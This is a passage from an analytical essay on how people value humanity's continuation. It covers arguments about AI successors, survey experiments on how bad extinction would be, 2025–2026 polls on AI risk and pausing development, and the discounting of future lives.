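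The argument is a weaker objection to a preference than to a theory of value. A person who wants two things will usually accept a little less of one for the sake of the other, so Ruth can coherently accept slightly worse lives so that humanity continues. But she has to say how much worse, and if her answer is 50 one day and 5,000 the next, it can't guide a close decision.

A person can also want humanity to continue for the sake of the dead. As Fanciullo reports, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that we would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for later generations if no later generations existed. A soldier who died to leave his grandchildren a free country would have died partly for nothing. The argument doesn't rely on the interests of unborn people, but its force depends on how many of the dead were thinking of the distant future, and most presumably had nearer descendants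 in mind.

### What has to continue

People who want humanity to continue may still disagree about whether intelligent machines could take its place. Torres (Salon, 2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If people died out and their machines carried on, this would be terminal extinction but perhaps not final extinction.

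Barnett thinks that this distinction undermines much of the opposition to rapid AI development. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he argues that the usual case for delay gives priority to the survival of the human species, which an impartial concern for well-being would not do. The future could still contain a vast amount of well-being, he says, if the machines that replaced us led good lives. He does not think this would make it acceptable for the machines to kill us.

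One reader replied that Barnett had overlooked a widespread preference for humanity not to go extinct. The reader saw no similar preference for having AI descendants, and said that pointing this out isn't prejudice. This is a plausible description of what people want, but it only partly answers Barnett's charge, because people can have prejudiced preferences.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that human successors would resemble us much more closely than AI successors would. He argues that human culture is very malleable and has changed about as fast as technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years. He expects the pace of economic and technological change to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, and thinks our descendants will then soon have values very different from ours, with or without AI. Hanson questions whether it can matter so much that some descendants come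 from metal and mathematics rather than sex and parenting.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks Hanson underestimates the differences. Companies may train AI systems to fit into a human economy without giving them anything like human values. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that laws against killing people will still protect us once AI systems hold most of the real power.

He finds the argument about human drift more interesting. If our descendants' values would drift until their world was worthless to us, he says, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control it more. That conclusion makes him uneasy, since any generation could use it to justify ruling later ones. But the conclusion is not a reason to be indifferent between human and machine successors.

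Carlsmith also separates drift from moral learning. An argument might persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, and he would then be glad that later people abolished it. Hanson describes a gloomier possibility, in which values change in ways the ancients would have hated even after hearing every argument. Ruth could welcome descendants who disagree with her for reasons she would accept, but recoil from those whose values were shaped merely by competition. Her preference would then depend on why values change as well as how much they change.

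The reasons for regretting a childless end lead to different answers about who could replace us. The following table shows roughly which successors each of them would allow:

| Reason for wanting humanity to continue | Machines with happy lives but alien interests | Machines that continue our science and art but feel nothing | Human beings whose values appal us |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people should have good lives (McMahan) | Yes | No | Yes, if their lives are good |
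| Humanity has value of its own (Frick) | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Others should carry on what we care about (Scheffler) | No | Perhaps | No |

People who fully agree about *The Children of Men* could therefore disagree about AI. In the novel nobody takes humanity's place, so all these reasons count against the outcome. If there are successors of some kind, the reasons can support different conclusions, and a person who has never had to choose among them may have no settled preference. Hanson reports from four decades among futurists and their audiences that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future but grow deeply uncomfortable when someone describes a distant one in plausible detail. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that some people want humanity to continue only as long as they picture it much as it is now.

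Even the word "human" becomes hard to apply. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of minds running on computers, originally copied from human brains and psychologically much like ours. Many people would hesitate to call this extinction. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is would presumably look for minds and bodies like ours, and might accept these copies but reject descendants who had become radically different from us. Someone who cares about good values might accept those descendants, provided they had changed for the right reasons.

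Mogensen adds that such puzzles arise less often the nearer the date. If a superintelligence killed everyone in 2035, people would not have had time to change much, and hardly anyone would need a theory of what counts as humanity to object. The puzzles are harder to avoid if AI harms no one. It might cure most diseases and make life so pleasant that people have fewer and fewer children, until after some centuries the last of them die content and only the machines remain. Only Ruth's wish for humanity to continue could count against this future, and she would have to decide whether the machines satisfy it.

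## What people say about extinction

Ruth is invented, and real people may care less than she does about whether humanity continues. Hardly anyone had asked them before the psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber put Parfit's comparison to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019).

In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad, and most felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it. The main experiment tested whether people think extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that nearly causes it.

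### Five versions of one question

Schubert and colleagues asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. (Parfit's middle case killed 99%, but the researchers chose 80% to make recovery seem plausible.) Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference.

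The researchers assigned 1,251 British participants at random to five versions:

- The standard version was the one just described.
- In the animal version, the catastrophes killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the sterilisation version, they left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, and killed nobody.
- The reminder version used the standard outcomes but told participants to consider the long-term consequences. It pointed out that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died.
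- In the good-future version, humanity would live on for a very long time, after a recovery if necessary, in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way". There would be no wars, crime or depression.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and gave the standard and good-future versions to 196 Oxford students. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

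| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people answering the standard version think mainly of the victims, most of whom die even in the smaller catastrophe. People feel less for zebras, and sterilisation kills no one, so in those versions the victims distract less from the end of the species. All the differences from the standard version were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the American sample, which fell just short.

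The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including 34 of the 99 students who saw the standard version. Some of them may have thought the survivors of a catastrophe would be better off dead. Counting everyone lowers the British figures to 19% for the standard version, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the good future, so the exclusions don't explain the pattern.

The sterilisation version comes closest to extinction by childlessness. More than half of the participants in both countries still thought sterilising the first 80% of people was a bigger step than sterilising the remaining 20%, although only the second step ends humanity. But sterilisation harms anyone who wants children, and the first step harms four times as many people as the second. Habryka's imaginary world, where everyone is infertile but otherwise happy, would be a better test.

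### How both sides use the experiment

Arguing against Habryka, Barnett cites a finding by Schubert and colleagues that people asked "in the most straightforward and unqualified way" do not find extinction uniquely bad. He takes this as evidence that the public has no strong concern for the long-term future. Someone on Habryka's side could cite the same paper, because a brief reminder about the long term doubled the share who did find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues also warn against treating answers to the unqualified question as people's well-considered views.

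The standard result is weaker evidence for Barnett than it looks, because people could give the majority answer whether they care very strongly about the future or not at all. With a world population of eight billion, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills 1.6 billion more. Suppose that Ruth counts every death equally and thinks the loss of all later generations is as bad as another four billion deaths. For her, the second catastrophe is worse than the first by the equivalent of 5.6 billion deaths. That is less than 6.4 billion, so she gives the majority answer, even though she considers the loss of humanity's future half as bad as the death of everyone alive. She would change her answer only if she thought that loss was worse than 4.8 billion deaths.

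The reminder told participants almost nothing new, since it is obvious that humanity has no future if it goes extinct. Yet the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. At least that share of people would therefore answer differently depending on whether someone had just mentioned the long term. Some participants may have taken the reminder, part of which was in bold type, as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

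A coherent person who cares about later people should think extinction is worse if those people would have had wonderful lives, because the loss is greater. The effect of the good future is therefore no sign of instability. In the first study, too, the better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be. But on average they expected a future only about as good as the present, so the 77% figure reflects what people think when they assume a future that most of them don't expect.

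In a blog post about the experiments, Schubert (2019) wrote that lay views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable". He noted that small changes of wording affect answers throughout psychology, but perhaps especially here, because the questions are hard and most people haven't thought much about them. This supports Habryka's suspicion that concern for humanity's future isn't particularly coherent, but it also makes it hard for either man to say which answer reflects what people really think.

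The researchers also surveyed people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited them mainly through a newsletter of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Of the 28 who answered the standard version's final question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. So some people hold this view without prompting, and it may be part of why they act. But many readers of the newsletter had probably met Parfit's argument before, so the result can't show whether other people would reach the same view by thinking about it.

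### Extinction against healthcare and poverty

Later studies confirm that most people think extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys that asked whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct within a century. In two American samples, 69% and 66% of people said bad, as did 70% in a Chinese sample. In each sample, fewer than one in ten said good, and between a fifth and just over a quarter said neither.

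People gave reasons beyond their own deaths for thinking extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. On average, they thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering, but worse if it did.

Another study suggests that some of this concern is for humanity's survival as such. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between a long history with few people alive at a time and a shorter, more crowded one. People preferred the longer one, for example a million people at a time for 300,000 years. Someone who only wanted as many good lives as possible would have no reason to care how those lives were spread over time.

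The priority people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. In the first American survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63% of 185 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In a later survey, 251 other Americans ranked eight goals. On average, they put preventing extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

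People disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction. Their rankings had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.73 places, compared with about 2.3 if answers had been spread evenly over all eight places. Many people must therefore have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom, so perhaps few of them chose sixth place, the average.

The 63% figure is also hard to reconcile with other answers from the same sample. Participants estimated the chance of extinction over the next hundred years and said how high the chance this century would have to be for prevention to deserve the very highest priority. The median estimate was 5%, and the median threshold was 30%. For 71% of participants, the threshold was higher than the estimate, which implies that preventing extinction should not be the highest priority now. Since 63% said that it should be, at least a third of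 the sample must have given conflicting answers. It is easy to agree with a grand statement, and some people probably did so without thinking about which other priorities it would displace.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment, half of the participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which made the scale of extinction more vivid. Their median threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they were no more willing than the others to prioritize preventing extinction over healthcare, education and three other causes. In a second experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by the size of its consequences. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, but didn't change their thresholds or priorities.

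Two deliberate attempts to change people's priorities failed, and the researchers suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed. But the groups that received no intervention gave very different answers in the two experiments. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other cause) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the group in January 2023 averaged 0.54 and the group in March averaged −0.68. Only the March group had to estimate the chance of extinction before comparing the causes, and writing down a low figure may have made the danger seem less pressing.

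### What the AI polls measure

These studies asked about extinction in general. In autumn 2026, pollsters asked Americans about AI while people in the industry were publicly warning that it could kill everyone.

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico combined the three groups, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes its summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". If Politico had counted only the first two groups, the figure would have been 37%.

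On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

Figures on public views about extinction measure different things: how likely people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, and what they want the government to do. People often cite these figures as if they all measured the same thing.

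Politico's first question is about likelihood, but it gives no date or number. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% can both call that a moderate risk. Quinnipiac's question combines likelihood with how bad the outcome would be. A grandmother might be very concerned about a 1% chance of losing her grandchildren, while a neighbour who expects the worst might have stopped worrying.

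Neither question shows what people think of humanity's long-term future, because even someone who cares only about their own family has reason to be concerned.

Belief in the danger doesn't make it a political priority either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. The title's claim that they "don't care" goes too far, since some may think that nothing can stop it, or may not believe what they told the pollster. But if their answers are sincere, they rank a likely end of humanity below at least two other issues.

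Support for a policy can also depend on more than belief in the danger. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk but only 48% wanted to pause development, so at least 15% saw the risk and did not choose a pause. Other people want to slow AI down for reasons unrelated to extinction. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver interviewed by the newspaper said his main worry was the loss of jobs, including his own. He would count towards the 64% even if he had never thought about the long-term future.

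### Slow down, pause or stop

Support for a pause depends on how the pollster describes it. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of Americans favoured a pause and 16% opposed it. A year later, Politico's poll found that 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue, with the rest unsure. Warnings about AI had grown louder in between, which would be more likely to raise support than to lower it. The difference in wording therefore explains the drop better than a change of mind does, although the polls also drew on different samples.

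Verasight's question attributed the idea of a pause to "some experts", described it as temporary, lasting until stronger regulations were in place, and gave no reason to refuse. Politico's question gave a reason for each side, according to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. Respondents who chose a pause were agreeing that AI was already good enough and that a pause would reduce the risks, while those who chose to continue were agreeing that more advanced AI could bring important benefits.

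Many people see good reasons both for and against developing advanced AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, majorities rated the benefits of expert-level and superhuman AI as good reasons to develop it and the risks as good reasons not to. A pollster who mentions only one side will probably get agreement from some people who would hesitate if they heard both.

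The options a poll offers also affect its results. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% preferred to slow down. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Both results can be right, because stopping until safety has been checked is a much milder demand than stopping for good. But a campaigner could quote the first as evidence that nearly a third of Americans want to stop, while an AI company could quote the second as evidence that almost nobody does.

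The general direction hardly changes, though. In the spring of 2025, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed and some mistakes. In Quinnipiac's poll, the people who chose to stop or slow down also add up to 77%. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) claims that the same majority prefers binding oversight however the question is framed. The institute argues for such oversight and chose the framings, which would be grounds for some suspicion, but other pollsters have found much the same.

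Americans therefore seem fairly sure that they want more caution about AI, but much less sure what form it should take. Even their preference for caution may conflict with their other aims. CBS News reports that Americans want to slow AI development down, and that most think the United States must develop AI faster than China. They can have both only if the United States already has enough of a lead, or if China slows down too.

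In all the samples, roughly two thirds to four fifths of people call extinction bad, however the question is worded, and in every version of Schubert's experiment most people ranked it as the worst outcome. The answers change when people are asked whether extinction is worse than a catastrophe with survivors, or whether preventing it matters more than healthcare. Each survey asked different people, so even the steady figures describe populations rather than individuals. If 70% of Americans call extinction bad in one year and 70% in another, some individuals may have changed their minds in each direction. Only asking the same people again would show how many have a firm preference.

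The AI polls also leave out the consequence of a slowdown that would matter most to someone like Ruth. Axios's question mentions delayed breakthroughs and Politico's mentions important benefits, but neither mentions that the respondent's mother might die because of the delay. Ruth could tell all of these pollsters that she wants AI companies to slow down, and still change her mind when she learns that the cure for Alzheimer's disease would come ten years later.

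## Delay: how much less people care about later harms

A ten-year wait for a cure matters to Ruth because her mother may not live through it. People with no relative at stake may also care when a harm happens. Someone might agree that it would be terrible if an AI killed everyone in 2300, and still mind it far less than the same event next year. Economists call this discounting, whether the reason is pure time preference or something else.

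### Steady and unsteady discounting

Exponential discounting reduces a harm's weight by the same percentage for each year of delay. At a yearly rate *r*, a harm *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of what it would count for now. At 3% a year, one death today counts as much as about 19 deaths a century from now, and eight billion deaths in the year 2800 would count for less than one death today.

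This is harsh on later generations, but it is consistent, because the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them. Ruth will make the same choice between saving one group and saving another ten years later, whether the first date is tomorrow or in 2300.

Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens out. Its usual formula is *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *A* is the size of the benefit, *D* is the delay in years and *k* sets how fast the value *V* falls. Suppose that Ruth's *k* is 0.1 and she can save either 100 people now or 150 people in ten years. The 100 are worth 100 to her, and the 150 are worth 150/2, or 75, so she saves the 100. If both dates were 30 years later, the 100 would be worth 100/4, or 25, and the 150 would be worth 150/5, or 30, so she would prefer to save the 150.

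If Ruth makes the second choice in 2026, she is choosing to save 150 people in 2066 over 100 people in 2056. She will keep that preference until 2046, when saving either group is worth as much to her as saving 50 people immediately. After that, she will prefer to save the smaller group. Someone who discounts exponentially at 5% a year would never switch, because saving the 150 would always be worth 92% as much to them as saving the 100.

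A voter like Ruth could keep supporting strict limits on AI that begin in thirty years, but oppose each set of limits when it is about to begin.

Over long periods, though, the hyperbolic formula gives later people much more weight. The table shows how many deaths at each date count as much as one death now.

| Years from now | Exponential, 3% a year | Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 2 |
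| 100 | 19 | 11 |
| 300 | about 7,100 | 31 |
| 1,000 | about 7 trillion | 101 |

So someone who discounts the future inconsistently may still care about extinction in the year 3000. If she became consistent by adopting a steady 3% discount rate, she would hardly care about it.

### Money, deaths and two comets

Governments often discount money at several percent a year, but part of the reason doesn't apply to deaths. In *Policymaking for Posterity*, Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) give the standard equation for the discount rate, δ + *g* × η. Here δ is pure time preference, *g* is the yearly growth of income per person, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. They quote the economist Martin Weitzman's easily remembered values of δ = 2%, *g* = 2% and η = 2, which give 6% a year.

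At a discount rate of 6% a year, a dollar in a century is worth about a third of a cent today. But four of those six percentage points are there because people in the future will probably be richer, and being killed is no smaller a loss to a rich person. If only the remaining 2% applies to deaths, one death now counts as much as about 7 deaths in a century, compared with about 340 at the full 6%.

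Summers and Zeckhauser doubt that even a low discount rate describes how people feel about future generations. They imagine a government that has one missile and can stop only one of two comets. The first comet has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the earth in 100 years, the second has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting it in 400 years, and either would wipe out all sentient life. Summers and Zeckhauser would fire at the second and suspect that most of their readers would too. Discounting at 1% a year favours firing at the first, because the extra 300 years cut the weight of the loss to about a twentieth, while the risk is only ten times as great.

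They grant that destroying the first comet would also protect the people who live between the two dates, but they don't think that makes up for the difference in risk. Ruth's hyperbolic formula gives the same answer, since it gives a loss in 400 years more than a quarter of the weight of one in 100 years. The example shows only what two economists would do and what they expect of their readers. Still, it is hard to feel that the later comet matters only one-twentieth as much.

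This generosity creates a problem because, if the weight given to later generations stops falling at some point, a tiny loss that continues forever will count for more than any loss today. Summers and Zeckhauser suspect that people who care about a distant generation haven't thought about how many will follow it. They compare this with surveys in which people would pay hardly more to save a large number of seabirds than to save a much smaller number. Similarly, someone might mind a loss to the people of 2400 almost as much as the same loss to everyone from 2400 onwards. Ignoring the number of generations affected would be a serious flaw in a preference about extinction, because extinction eliminates every later generation.

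Summers and Zeckhauser also point out that people mind causing harm more than failing to prevent it. Most people would never drop litter in a park, yet they walk past litter that others have dropped. Summers and Zeckhauser see no obvious reason why this concern about causing harm should depend on how long the harm takes to arrive. They are writing mainly about climate change, but the point also applies to harm from superintelligence, which people would have built, and not to harm from a comet.

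### Saving strangers now or later

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports the best-known survey on discounting lives, conducted by telephone in 1990 and 1991 with some 3,000 American households in Maryland, in the Washington area and across the country. In a typical question, respondents chose between two pollution programmes that cost the same, only one of which the government could afford. One would save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. Depending on the answer, the interviewer then made the second programme more or less attractive and asked again.

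From the answers, the researchers worked out how many lives saved later the median respondent would count as equal to one life saved now:

| Delay | Lives equal to one life now | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

The yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows, as it does in hyperbolic discounting. Anyone who held all of these median views would reverse some choices if both options were delayed equally. She would save 100 people now rather than 300 in 25 years, because she would value the 300 the same as 50 people saved now (300/6). But she would save 300 people in 50 years rather than 100 in 25 years, because she would value the 300 the same as about 27 people saved now (300/11) and the 100 the same as about 17 (100/6).

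However, no one person necessarily holds all of these views, because the figures for different delays come mostly from different people, and partly from different places. Two comparisons are fairly safe, because the interviewers gave half of the Maryland households a delay of 25 years and the other half 100, and split the national sample in the same way between five and ten. In both, the discount rate is lower for the longer delay. This is good evidence that the public as a whole does not discount lives at a steady rate, but weaker evidence that any individual would change her mind as a date drew near.

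Respondents also disagreed widely around these medians. Given a choice between saving 100 lives today and 7,000 lives in a century, 47% chose the 100. About one in ten preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people. Summers and Zeckhauser cite the survey as a sign that people give distant generations more weight than any plausible interest rate would. That is true at a rate of 6%, but at a steady 3%, one life today equals only 19 lives in a century, and the median respondent wanted 44.

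For delays of 25 years or more, respondents with children under 18 at home discounted later lives more steeply than other respondents, by about one and a half percentage points a year. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children. This counts against the hope that love for one's children will lead to concern for the distant future, since in this survey it seems to have made parents favour the present.

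### The same choice described by generation

Asking the question differently can make the discounting disappear. In 2003 Shane Frederick, a decision researcher, reported putting several versions of the choice to 401 people. The answers to many versions showed no preference for the present generation over later ones. One version compared a programme that would save 300 lives in "your generation" with another that would save 100 each in "your generation", "your children's generation" and "your grandchildren's generation". Four in five people chose the equal split.

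Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) built on that question in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, a British survey of nearly 10,000 adults interviewed at home between 2013 and 2015. Respondents chose among three health policies, each of which would save six million lives in total. The first would save 3 million people in their own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. The second would save nobody in their own generation and 3 million in each of the other two. The third would save 2 million in each generation.

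Only 13% chose the policy that did most for their own generation. The researchers worried that people had picked equal shares because they looked fair, so they asked a new sample about a third policy that saved 1, 2 and 3 million instead of equal numbers. The share who favoured their own generation rose to 23%. When other respondents answered similar questions about preventing floods, 29% and 32% favoured their own generation.

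These results seem to contradict the American ones. Anyone who thinks that one life now is worth six in 25 years should choose the first policy, because all three save the same number of people and the first saves them soonest. Graham and colleagues calculate that a standard economic appraisal would also rank it first. They conclude that many people share a concern for future generations.

The British questions may partly measure a preference for saving the young over the old, rather than for saving later lives over earlier ones. Each policy was to start the following year and run for thirty years, and for many respondents all three generations would be alive for most of that time. A grandmother who chose to save her grandchildren's generation could have been thinking of children who might die the next year. Cropper's respondents strongly favoured the young. The median respondent thought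 that saving one 20-year-old was worth as much as saving seven or eight 60-year-olds.

The questions also mention people whom respondents love or expect to love, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge, while "200 lives 25 years from now" could be anyone's. Since every policy saved six million lives, the survey could not measure how many lives in their own generation people would give up to save more later.

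The preference for the present is not firm across the two surveys, because it reverses when a question asks about generations instead of dates. The opposite preference has been tested only in an easy case, since the generations it favours are the next two.

### Caring less or expecting less

A person can discount a later benefit because it might never arrive, while caring just as much about the people who would receive it. A government may cancel the programme, or somebody may find a cheaper way to save the same lives. Suppose Ruth cares equally about people at every date but thinks that any long-term plan has a 3% chance of failing each year. She would then give a plan about a 5% chance of surviving a century, so her answers would be almost the same as those of someone who discounts the people themselves at 3% a year.

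In *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, Seth Herd (2024) argues that people usually barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, which he thinks is obvious from talking to them and watching politics. Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that discounting can come from caring less about the future or from doubting that the expected good will come about. He thinks economists often observe the second, or a mixture, and report it as the first. In *Valuing future life and future lives*, Frederick (2006) also distinguishes discounting one's own later welfare from discounting that of other people who will be alive later. For example, someone may neglect their pension without thinking that anyone's grandchildren matter less.

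The reasons people gave Cropper's interviewers fit the second kind quite well. Among respondents in the Washington area who chose the present every time, 31% said technical progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said the future is uncertain. Nearly half gave reasons unrelated to how much later people matter. But 32% said one should live day by day, which sounds more like caring less about the future.

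Surveys in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China in 2019 found that most people say they care about future generations. *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) uses these surveys to examine whether people who oppose policies for the future care too little about it or don't trust the policies and the institutions behind them. People could oppose a long pause in AI development for either reason, and a poll that measures only support for the pause will not show which.

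Researchers can separate doubt from indifference by telling people how certain a future benefit is. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) asked 246 Americans to choose between saving one person today for certain and saving ten people in the future with a stated certainty, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The ten people would live 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now. Someone who counts everyone equally should choose the ten as soon as the certainty passes 10%. Someone who switches only at 75% treats an expected 7.5 lives in the future as equal to one life today.

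People chose to save the ten future people more often when the stated certainty of saving them was higher, so doubt does affect these choices. But they also required more certainty the further in the future the ten people were. Since the question had already fixed the certainty, they seem to care less about people further in the future, unless they didn't believe the figure. They could reasonably doubt a researcher's guarantee that their decision would save ten people in 100,000 years.

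People who still chose to save ten lives in 100,000 years over one today can't have been discounting exponentially at any ordinary rate. Even if the rescue were guaranteed, a constant rate above about 0.002% a year would make the ten lives worth less than the one. Further experiments by Law and colleagues suggest that feeling certain makes people care more about later generations, and that the link is not just due to concern making people feel certain.

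Uncertainty about a risk can even produce what looks like a preference reversal. Suppose Ruth cares equally about everybody but thinks a rescue plan's yearly chance of collapse is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The plan then has about a 63% chance of lasting ten years. She expects a plan that would save 150 people in ten years to save 94, so she prefers saving 100 now. If both rescues were 30 years later, she would expect the earlier one to save 39 people and the later one 51, so she would prefer the later one.

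Ruth makes the same two choices that hyperbolic discounting produced, but this time she will stick to them. If the plan is still running after 30 years, she will have learned that it is probably the sturdy kind, and she will be willing to wait for the 150. So the two choices alone don't show that someone is inconsistent over time.

### When the sum is too hard

People may also give hyperbolic answers because they find the question difficult. Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea attribute much of the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money to this difficulty. In their experiments, much the same pattern appeared in problems that required similar calculations but involved no waiting, so impatience couldn't explain it there. The pattern was also stronger among people who were unsure of their answers or chose inconsistently.

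Suppose someone wants to discount the future by 4% a year and is asked what £100 in 40 years is worth to her now. The correct answer is about £20, but few people can work that out in their heads. If she knows only that it is well below £100, she may name a moderate figure, and a similar one whether the delay is 20 years or 80. Her answers will then fall too much over short delays and too little over long ones, which is the hyperbolic shape.

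The experiments were about money, so applying their results to lives is an inference. But a question about lives in 25 years is surely no easier than one about pounds, and Cropper's respondents had to answer it during a 12-to-15-minute telephone call. They also discounted lives and money at similar rates, with medians over five years of 16.8% for lives and 20% for a lottery prize. That similarity would be less surprising if people were using the same rough rule for both than if their answers about lives reflected a considered view of what strangers' lives are worth.

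Even for money, estimates of the discount rate vary greatly with the setting. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which the average adult discounted at about 33% a year, while economists who model whole economies typically use about 5%. It also cites a study in which people were more patient when surrounded by natural rather than urban landscapes. A government that took its discount rate from such answers could therefore get a different rate depending on where it surveyed people.

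### When the danger is extinction

Growiec and Prettner study how the risk of human extinction affects patience. In their model, each person has a chance *m* of dying each year, and humanity has a chance *M* of going extinct. People in the model give later benefits less weight only because those who would enjoy them may not be alive.

A purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's benefits by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), because she doesn't care whether she dies alone or with everyone else. A person who cares about her whole family line multiplies by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*), where *b* is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel and only 1 − *M* remains. Her own mortality no longer makes her impatient, because her children will enjoy what she does not live to see. The risk of extinction still does, because extinction would kill her children too.

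A third version considers the survival of a person's genes. A child carries only half of them, so births make up for only part of the loss when someone dies. Extinction risk adds to impatience in every version.

For example, let *m* be 1% and *M* be 0.5%. The selfish person discounts at about 1.5% a year and the person with a stable family line at 0.5%. If both come to believe that the extinction risk is 2%, their rates rise to about 3% and 2%. The rate doubles for the selfish person and quadruples for the one who cares about her descendants.

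Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger of extinction, the more impatient people become and the less reason they have to invest in preventing it. The arithmetic supports this if the danger never passes. With a steady population, and each year of survival counting as one, the expected future is worth 1/*M* years, where *M* is the annual risk of extinction. That is 200 years at a risk of 0.5% and 50 years at 2%. Cutting this year's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about ten weeks in the safer world but less than three in the more dangerous one, because humanity would probably die out soon from another cause anyway.

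Superintelligence may be different, because much of the risk could fall in the years around its launch. If this year's risk is 2% but every later year's is 0.5%, the same small cut is again worth ten weeks. The danger then gives people no reason to neglect reducing it. Growiec and Prettner allow for a similar exception. People who believe that a measure such as pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities will lower future risk can support it and become more patient at the same time.

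### What a government should do with the discount

The people in this model are impatient but perfectly consistent, and they care about everyone in their family line, however late they are born. Real people are less consistent, but the surveys provide better evidence that they doubt distant benefits and find the questions confusing than that their preferences about lives reverse over time. None of the surveys described here questioned the same respondents again years later to see whether they had changed their minds.

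What a government should do depends on why people discount later harms. If citizens care less about later people, a government that follows their preferences should discount those people too. If the discount comes from bad arithmetic, it isn't a preference. If citizens only doubt that a safety plan will work, the government should estimate how likely the plan is to work and then count the lives in full. Officials who reduced the plan's benefits by its chance of failure, and then reduced them again because voters discount the future, would be counting the same doubt twice.

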